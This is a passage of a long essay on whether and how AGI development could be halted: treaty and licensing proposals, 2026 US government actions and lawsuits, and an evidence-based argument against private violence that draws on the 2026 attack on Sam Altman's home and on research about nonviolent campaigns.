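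That is a good answer to someone who opposes safety testing because of China. It doesn't help the case for a one-country ban, which would give up the country's whole lead. The draft treaty's designers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted and nobody else did, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

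Grace replies to Alexander that restraint is not radical. She argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

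She also thinks people picture the wrong things when they hear "slow down AI". Some imagine terrorism or sabotage, and others a perfect world government, but there are ordinary options in between. Researchers can decline to do certain work, funders can move their money, companies can agree in advance when to pause, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. Grace notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without any treaty, because hardly anyone wants to. If AGI would probably kill its builder along with everyone else, spreading accurate information would achieve much of what a ban would. But that only helps if the danger is clear enough for builders to see in time, and in the game above, one unconvinced builder can cause a lot of trouble.

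Some of the restrained technologies on her list support her argument better than others, and the genetic modification of humans is among the stronger cases. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Rival countries adopted similar limits without a binding treaty between them. However, a state that allowed edited babies would wait decades for any advantage, while AI companies expect theirs within a few years.

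Grace also says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. The agency introduced the rule in 1979, after some children in a 1960s trial developed rheumatic fever, and revoked it in 2005. "Banned" is slightly too strong, since a small trial took place shortly before the rule was revoked. But the case supports her claim that regulators can hold back a very valuable technology for decades. It is also a warning, because the caution may have long outlasted the reason for it.

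Grace also lists biological weapons, but they are her least reassuring example. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This case resembles AGI more than gene editing does, because the Soviet government believed that its rival was cheating and that it stood to gain military power. Grace is right that people don't inevitably build whatever is profitable, but when the potential gain is that large, restraint requires a way to check that others are complying.

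### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

People have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is offered as an illustration and admits that its writers are not policymakers. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a longer version, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its fifteen articles. The treaty would begin as a deal between the United States and China, which other countries would then join. Those two would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and a technical body under it would carry out inspections.

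The first step would be to find the advanced AI chips, which are easier to control than software because so few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Inspectors would watch the factories and approve every sale. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips already in circulation, using sales records, power consumption and informants. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a standard NVIDIA chip for AI) would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory may have that many.

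Developers could freely train models using up to 10²² operations. Above that, they would have to report their code and data and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could pause the run if something alarmed them. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This threshold helps explain the 16-chip limit, since 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would need two to four years to do 10²⁴ operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

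This is a severe limit. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap, and GPT-4 was the first of them. The draft would let people keep using existing models but ban training new ones on that scale. MIRI sets the cap so low because no one knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be fatal. MIRI also wants to act before such a system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would be far more intrusive. With each year of delay, limiting training is less likely to be enough, because it is more likely that a model too dangerous to run already exists.

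The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It would prohibit or control work on training methods that bring general AI closer to superintelligence, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of spreading training across many sites to evade inspectors. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain legal. The designers say they dislike restricting research and normally think it a bad idea. They expect the restrictions to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, whom the authorities would interview. In the United States, such rules would face First Amendment obstacles, since courts allow the government to forbid publication in advance only in very narrow circumstances.

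Any member could request a short-notice inspection of another, and a member accused of cheating would have five days to respond. Penalties would start with extra monitoring and sanctions, and as a last resort members could attack a facility developing superintelligence. If the Council must also be unanimous in finding a violation, the United States and China could each block a verdict against itself. This seems to be why the draft commits both countries to checking on each other with their own intelligence services.

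*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt with no end date, which may last decades. It suggests conditions for ending the halt, such as years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. According to the paper, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Members could leave with 12 months' notice, during which they would have to cooperate in giving up the means to build superintelligence. It is hard to see why a country that was leaving in order to build it would cooperate.

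Carlsmith doubts that a total halt could last for decades, because too many actors could develop AI unsafely, new leaders may pull their countries out, and research on algorithms is hard to police. He would prefer a system that allows work on alignment, including by AI, and lets developers proceed to the next level once they meet a standard for it. This would require less of governments, but someone would have to judge, under heavy commercial pressure, when a system is safe. MIRI's cap would replace that judgment with a count of operations, which is easier than assessing what an AI might do.

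The designers concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will to do so does not exist, so they propose a gradual start. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and count their own chips. They would then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.

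### Aguirre's caps, liability and licences

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop AGI as well as superintelligence, with a looser cap and more reliance on ordinary law. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the combination is what makes it dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but does nothing else. He would let companies build powerful "Tool AI" such as these, provided at least one of the three properties was weak or absent.

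Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets out his plan, which he calls closing the gates, in four stages. First, the US government asks companies not to carry out training runs above 10²⁷ operations. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Second, within about a year, companies must register all runs above 10²⁵ operations, and chipmakers must build in controls that make large clusters need regular permission from a remote supervisor. Third, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the last stage, chips report their use directly to the agency, which can lower the cap as algorithms improve or raise it if safety research succeeds.

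The opening move fits the stag hunt well. If America openly makes its pause conditional on how others respond, they have a reason to join, and America limits its loss if they don't.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training becomes illegal above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Reporting begins at | 10²² operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Cap on the speed of running AI | None | 10²⁰ operations per second |
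| Main barrier to AGI below the training cap | Limits on research | Liability and licences |
| First step | Joint US–Chinese promises | American pause |

A cap a thousand times higher leaves much more room for useful AI, but also for AGI. Aguirre admits that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. The cap and the speed limit, which is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s, are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on the law to make AGI below those limits unattractive.

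Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for the harm it did even if they had taken every reasonable care. Executives could face criminal charges for the worst negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for exemption. In the two-developer game, liability lowers the payoff for racing, much as the fine does. But it works only if someone survives the disaster to sue. A developer that expected AGI either to make a fortune or to kill everyone would have little to fear from the courts, and Aguirre grants that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

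He therefore adds licences. A developer would need a national authority to approve its plan before training AGI. Before release, it would have to guarantee that the system was controllable, aligned with human values and fitted with an off switch that nobody could remove. No one can currently guarantee this, so a strict regulator would have to refuse every application. That would amount to a ban on releasing AGI until alignment research caught up, though a lenient regulator could treat the guarantee as a formality.

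Carlsmith suspects that limiting ourselves to tools would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes, because some of them depend on combining the three properties. Aguirre himself acknowledges that the rules will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster, and that better algorithms may one day make the amount of compute irrelevant. Both plans therefore depend on AGI continuing to need large, visible clusters of chips. As long as it does, step 2 is a claim more about governments' willingness to act than about their ability.

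### Where the law stood in late 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

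The institute also released a poll in which 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Both positions go further than wanting AI to slow down, which majorities supported in later polls. Because the 64% combines both answers, it measures support for a conditional ban like the one in the statement. The poll has two weaknesses as evidence: the institute campaigns for that ban, and it is easier to support a ban in a poll than to vote for one and accept its drawbacks.

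Meanwhile the US government began deciding which models companies could release. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose one without Congress's authority. Then, on 12 June, the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that people at first wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out. Two weeks later it was clear that Anthropic was not the only company affected, because OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such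 a process should not "become the long-term default".

An October analysis in Lawfare says Anthropic's models returned on 1 July and describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials step in arbitrarily and after the fact, and suggests that the motive was a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its AI.

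These events are useful evidence about step 2 because they show that a government hostile to regulation can take a leading model off the market at short notice, and that the companies comply. But officials were controlling release, and the danger in step 1 could come from a system that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratory. Their action also doesn't count as lawful force, because a company can't obey rules it hasn't seen. A ban would need a statute, which Congress has not passed. Ali Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this might change after the midterm elections, in which Democrats who stress the need for regulation won back control of Congress.

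Others have turned to the courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they want an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure it is aligned with human values.

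In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past attacks by AI agents and warnings from Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list developing AGI or superintelligence among the practices they consider unlawful. In effect, they are asking a judge to rule that existing law already bans AGI.

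No court has ruled on this. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge to apply a consumer protection law to a catastrophe that has not happened. The executives' statements do make it harder for the companies to call the risk imaginary. But even a complete victory would bind only five American developers and leave their Chinese competitors free to catch up.

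## Would private violence stop AGI from being built?

An attack on one AI company would achieve much less than a court order stopping five of them. Yet step 5, applied to private violence, is the claim that such attacks would lower the overall chance of extinction. Whether they would is a question of fact, though most people would condemn them even if they did.

### How much an attack could change

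In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that private violence would not stop AGI from being built. His first reason is that individuals can be replaced. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close the company, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. No single scientist is essential either. Many people are looking for the advances that AGI requires, so if one of them never makes the next advance, someone else will make another a few months later.

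Companies are replaceable too, because the supply of chips limits the industry more than the number of firms does. NVIDIA was worth $4.5 trillion when Yudkowsky wrote, because customers wanted more AI chips than it had to sell. If one AI company collapsed, the others would buy its share of the chips, and NVIDIA would still sell everything it made.

A halt therefore has to hold everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, Yudkowsky writes, a superintelligence built there could still kill people in every other country. He made the same point to the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres, who later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar regulations. This makes AGI unlike most causes. Campaigners who block one coal-fired power station leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay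 everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

Suppose AGI is three years away and the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so that quadrupling the workforce only doubles the pace. If 5% of the world's AI researchers left permanently and weren't replaced, the pace would fall by about 2.5% and AGI would arrive about four weeks later. Replacing them would shorten the delay.

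Yudkowsky's argument is weakest where he treats people as interchangeable. A company's founder may have influence that no successor could match, at least for a year or two. But nobody can know in advance whether the successor will be more or less careful, and some of the people now in charge, such as Amodei, have asked governments to help control the pace of AI development.

He also overstates the case against partial measures. If slowing one company or one country were always pointless, much of the peaceful campaign would be pointless too. Coxon's resignation, for example, almost certainly didn't delay AI by even a day, but it gave the public an insider's testimony about Anthropic. A national law can become the first part of a treaty, as the added export rule suggests. An attack that slows one company doesn't lead to further steps like these.

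### What a law can do that an attack cannot

Yudkowsky accepts that a worldwide halt needs force behind it. He quotes P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and grants that it is partly true. But people who pay their taxes do not get shot. In a well-run state, force comes from a few authorities whose rules ordinary people can learn. Even if a law is unjust, such as one that takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, the peasant can escape violence by obeying it.

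In the two-developer race, a fine worked because it applied to whichever developer raced, so each could stop without losing to the other. An attacker cannot give developers that assurance, because he can reach only some of them, cannot credibly promise safety to a company that stops, and cannot keep its rivals from taking over its customers and chips. If a company gave in to him, its rivals would continue the race without it.

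One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that force counts as vigilantism just because someone other than the state uses it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because Parliament was loyal to norms the king was violating, not because it was part of the state. The commenter added that states often use force capriciously, for instance by letting prosecutors decide whom to charge.

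The commenter is right about states, as the American government's unpublished rules for AI models showed. Yudkowsky himself says he is describing an ideal that not all countries meet.

But Parliament's example is of little use to a private attacker. Parliament could pass laws, raise taxes, command an army and make peace, and the people it governed could find out what it required of them. Even so, its side strayed from the norms it was defending. In December 1648 the army kept out the members who opposed putting the king on trial, and the rest had him executed within two months. An individual acting alone has none of Parliament's institutions and nobody to restrain him. He also has less excuse for force if he lives in a country where courts are hearing suits against AI companies and voters can change the legislature.

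### What an attack could cost

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that violence would also make extinction more likely, and many of its reasons are political. Voters would come to see everyone worried about AI as an extremist. Politicians would cancel meetings with safety researchers, and governments would move decisions about AI from public hearings to classified ones run by defence agencies. Banks and web hosts might cut off peaceful campaign groups. A treaty needs China, whose government tolerates no private violence and so would probably stop talking to any movement linked to it.

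Violence would also do harm inside the laboratories. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, keep research secret and weaken protections for whistleblowers. Managers would start to see employees who raised concerns as possible threats. Cautious people would find it harder to get hired, and fewer of them would want to work there, leaving decisions to people who worry less about risk.

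These predictions are plausible, but the post offers no data for them, and at least one looks too strong: that a single act of violence would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently. Three months after the attack on Altman's home, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and most Americans in later polls still said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. One attack, which the movement's leaders immediately condemned, does not seem to have discredited the cause, though a series of attacks might, particularly if people died.

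A commenter on the post similarly objected that violent environmental groups have done little harm to the reputation of mainstream climate campaigners. The same commenter asked why the post considers attacks on people more than on property. Destroying equipment would delay a company, but the industry has the money to replace it, and governments that regard AI as vital to national security would then protect the equipment more heavily. As the post notes, AI companies also share computing facilities with hospitals and emergency services, so damaging those facilities could kill bystanders.

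Another commenter argued that people who favour violence are unlikely to correct arguments against it, so mistakes in those arguments may go unnoticed and spread. The post's author replied that he had asked two AI systems to look for errors. One suggested that he set out the best case for violence, but he declined because he feared someone would quote it out of context. His caution is understandable, but it means readers hear mostly one side.

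### Could violence deter people or buy time?

Even if violence could not stop AGI, it might frighten people out of the field, or delay AGI long enough for governments to negotiate and for researchers to make progress on alignment.

Deterrence works best when the target can avoid the threat without giving up too much. The people who matter most to AI development would give up a lot by leaving, since they earn enormous salaries and believe they are building the most valuable technology in history. They can also hire guards. The first to leave would probably be those who already had doubts about the work, so the laboratories would lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous step. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that leaders who feared for their lives might speed up, hoping to be safer once they had the most powerful system.

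Delay is the better argument, because extra time would be valuable. But whether an attack helps depends on how it affects the chance of using that time well. If governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a working halt before AGI arrives, and each extra month adds half a percentage point, a four-week delay adds about half a point. But if the attack also makes politicians less willing to address the issue, and cuts the chance of agreement by a tenth, it takes away about two points. To break even, it would have to delay AI work worldwide by more than four months. In the earlier example, losing 5% of all AI researchers caused less than a quarter of that delay.

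These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the result. But an attacker would have to predict both the delay and the backlash correctly, without controlling either. Someone who thinks a treaty has no chance has less to lose from a political backlash. Even then, extra time helps only if alignment researchers can use it, and frightened companies would shut those researchers out.

Yudkowsky suggests a quicker way to judge, which is to look at the people who taunt believers for staying peaceful. If they thought violence would hold AI back, he argues, they would be afraid of provoking it, so their taunts show that they expect to gain from it. This is weak evidence, since people post taunts without thinking about the effects, and those who do think about them can be wrong. A more serious example is governments, which often infiltrate protest movements to provoke them into violence and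 create an excuse for a crackdown, according to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

### Violent and peaceful campaigns since 1900

Yudkowsky also writes that, according to statistics, movements committed to nonviolence are more successful, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth's 2020 article extended the count to 2019, with a time limit of one year from the campaign's peak.

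| Campaigns | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to the number of people who take part. More people will join a strike or a march than an armed group, and a government that shoots unarmed crowds risks losing its own supporters. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. The evidence for part of their explanation was weaker, because campaigns had far better chances when soldiers and police stopped obeying orders, but nonviolent methods did not make this significantly more likely.

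Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, challenged the finding itself by re-running the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own, although the book's table marked it as highly significant. A footnote explained that the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. This does not refute the theory, because if nonviolence works by attracting crowds, a model that holds crowd size fixed will hide some of its effect. But Dworschak also found that adding just one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

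The list probably omits more than one failed nonviolent campaign, because a peaceful movement that fizzled out may leave hardly any trace, while historians record a failed rebellion that killed thousands. Dworschak cites a researcher who found 13 South American campaigns missing from the list. Of the 11 that were nonviolent, only three had succeeded. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) added omitted cases and others from the nineteenth century, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%.

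In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for saying that nonviolence works substantially better than violence. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

Yudkowsky's "statistics show" is therefore too confident. The raw gap in success rates is large, but groups may take up arms where peaceful methods have no hope, which would make violence look less effective than it is. The same caution applies to two newer findings. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) reports that peaceful campaigns also tend to succeed sooner, which matters to anyone who thinks there is no time for them. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) finds that ethnic minorities have done better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones, although campaigns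 made up only of excluded groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups.

Even the 26% success rate gives little support to step 5. The violent campaigns in the original study come mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They were insurgencies with fighters, territory and often foreign backing, and they fought to change who ruled one country. A handful of people attacking AI companies would have none of those resources and would need to change what every country does.

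### Terrorism and radical factions

Research on terrorism is more relevant, because it covers smaller groups that try to frighten governments into changing policy. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together they achieved about three of their 42 policy objectives (7%). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed, whatever they demanded. A group that targeted AI engineers and executives would also be attacking civilians. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, an overview of the field, Abrahms later found that attacks on civilians were still the best explanation for failure after he accounted for each group's strength and the scale of its aims.

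The 7% may be too low as a general rate. It comes from a list of groups that the United States still regarded as enemies after 2001, which leaves out any that had already won and entered government. It also counts only stated objectives, and governments sometimes grant part of what a group's wider public wants while refusing the group itself. Even if violence might frighten politicians into making such concessions on AI regulation, most Americans already want AI to slow down and can vote for candidates who agree. The movement therefore does not need violence to make its wishes known, and it has a good deal of public support to lose.

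A violent faction's effect on the moderates on its own side is less clear. Chenoweth reports that movements that use some violence, such as street fighting with police, tend to be less successful than those that stay nonviolent. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third before 2010 to more than half in the following decade, while success rates fell. But the violence may not have caused the failures, since harsh governments both provoke violence and defeat movements. Chenoweth also cites Omar Wasow's research on black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, which found that violence by protesters pushed white voters toward the Republicans in 1968. This case is useful because it concerns policy in a democracy, and the data set of 323 campaigns omits the civil rights movement.

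Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and one set suggests the opposite. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people online. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a faction of the same movement that used tactics such as property destruction. The contrast made the moderates seem more reasonable.

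This is the best evidence that violence might help a cause, but it measures much less than step 5 requires. Participants judged descriptions of groups, without the frightened neighbours, police investigations or cancelled meetings that a real attack could bring. The moderate group gained support, but no law changed. After a real attack, people may not distinguish the factions so clearly. Other experiments provide less evidence that violence helps. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of studies in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Based on this and other research, the commenter was 80% confident that violent protests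 don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire.

### Does history hide the violence that worked?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought that the historical record was biased. One argued that peaceful revolutionaries are happy to be remembered that way, while violent ones who win erase or justify what they did, and that people in power have an interest in telling the discontented that violence never works. The reader pointed to the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union, who took power by force, and to people who held university posts after belonging to the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s.

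The first two examples show that violence can succeed, though both were wars fought by armies. The Weathermen example shows only that some members had good careers afterwards, which was not the group's goal. Relabelling is unlikely to have distorted the count of violent campaigns much, since a war with 1,000 battle deaths is hard to hide. It could matter more among the campaigns labelled nonviolent. By Chenoweth's count, about 40% of those had a violent fringe, and nobody knows for certain how much the fringe contributed when they won.

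Even if violence has worked more often than the record suggests, a revolution has to topple a government only once, whereas a halt to AGI has to last for years in every country able to build it, with inspectors whom rival governments trust. The reader who doubted the record still opposed violence, because violent uprisings give power to whoever is best at violence. Someone able to frighten an entire industry into submission "may have a much different vision for the world" from the people who wanted AGI stopped, and might prefer to own the technology.

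## Do warnings of extinction lead people to violence?

A few people may attempt private violence even if it cannot stop AGI, and when they do, some critics blame those who warn of extinction. The dispute centres on an attack early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The firebomb set a gate on fire but hurt nobody.

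### The attack and the court case

Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had come to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press that, according to the criminal complaint, the document also discussed AI's danger to humanity and impending extinction. If the prosecutors are right, he accepted step 1 of the argument and acted on step 6.

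The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state charges, which together carry 19 years to life in prison. The defendant also faces federal explosives and firearms charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer called the incident "a property crime, at best", according to The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026).

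Most of the argument in court has been about his mental health. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing in May at which the defence said he had sought treatment for psychosis, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public.

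On 8 July the court heard that the defendant's diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. His lawyers said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the alleged attack, but they were not seeking diversion for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. It was also uncertain whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

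Both sides' accounts of his state of mind could be true, since a person with psychosis can plan for weeks. He may have been ready to kill because of his illness and chosen his target because of what he had read.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and their rules on violence

The attack drew attention to two campaign groups, which Goldman (2026) profiled for Fortune in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development and rejects all lawbreaking. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organisation, says she expelled two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members have risked arrest at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI forbids violence, including damage to property. This is a sensible definition for a campaign group because a fire meant for an empty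 building can kill someone, and most of the public would call it violent anyway.

Its rule did not prevent an alarm in November 2025, when callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. An AI safety advocate phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

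Both groups also condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public forums. PauseAI found 34 messages from him over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI says he joined its forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. That was several months before the attack.

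The groups' rules kept violent talk off their forums but could not change the mind of someone who left. Kirchner's case is more awkward for the movement. He had helped to found a nonviolent group whose members often cited Stephan and Chenoweth's research on peaceful campaigns, so he almost certainly knew the arguments against violence.

### The charge that warnings incite attacks

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the November lockdown. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects that Elmore and others keep "raising the stakes about doom". When prominent people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent, she argues, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". In her view, young, anxious followers looking for a purpose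 can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to attack anyone. She asks how long those "fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility for this.

Other critics of political rhetoric call this kind of effect "stochastic terrorism": speech that makes an attack likely without anyone being able to say who will carry it out. The idea makes mathematical sense. If a message reaches ten million people, and each independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of acting violently on it, the chance of at least one attack is

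*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000*,

or about 63%. The speaker could then expect an attack even though every individual reader was almost certainly harmless.

The journalist Dee gives a more sympathetic version in *Fighting technology is futile* (2026). She writes that if you tell an unstable young person that the people running AI companies will destroy his future, and that time to stop them is running out, you have "handed him a premise he can act on". She compares the warnings to a loaded gun left within reach of someone who is suicidal. But she doubts this is radicalisation in the usual sense, and she sees no obvious remedy. She sees the attackers as hopeless people who pick up an idea second-hand, without its caveats, and Moreno-Gama's own writing as Yudkowsky's argument without the calls for peaceful politics.

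This explains better than Weiss-Blatt does how someone could read a book that proposes a treaty and come away wanting to kill. It also shows a weakness in the movement's defence, because a leader's condemnation of violence is one of the caveats that someone who gets the argument second-hand may never see. But the explanation fits Moreno-Gama better than Kirchner, because Dee writes that the attackers "aren't the people you meet at organized events", and Kirchner organised such events.

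The charge also covers more people than the critics seem to intend. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Signing it was hardly incitement to attack his home, although his name gave the warning more weight than most activists' names could. The industry's advertising might contribute too. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), the experts interviewed think that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. A salesman who tells the public that AI will take their jobs whatever they do also makes a tiny fraction of his listeners more dangerous. If foreseeably raising the odds of violence is enough to make someone guilty, both the activists and the companies are guilty, as is almost anyone who tells a large audience about a serious wrong.

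### Should people stop warning?

A newspaper reporting that a factory has been poisoning a river can foresee that some reader might attack the manager. We would still want it to print the story, because people need to know about the poison and most of them will stop drinking the water, sue the company or vote. Warnings about AGI are needed in the same way, since no legislature will ban something if its voters have never heard that it is dangerous. If people who fear extinction kept quiet to avoid provoking an attack, they would also give up the lawful methods that make an attack seem unnecessary.

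American law is similar. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A book arguing that AI will kill everyone and that governments should sign a treaty is far from meeting that test. But Weiss-Blatt's complaint is about moral responsibility, and a lot of legal speech is still irresponsible.

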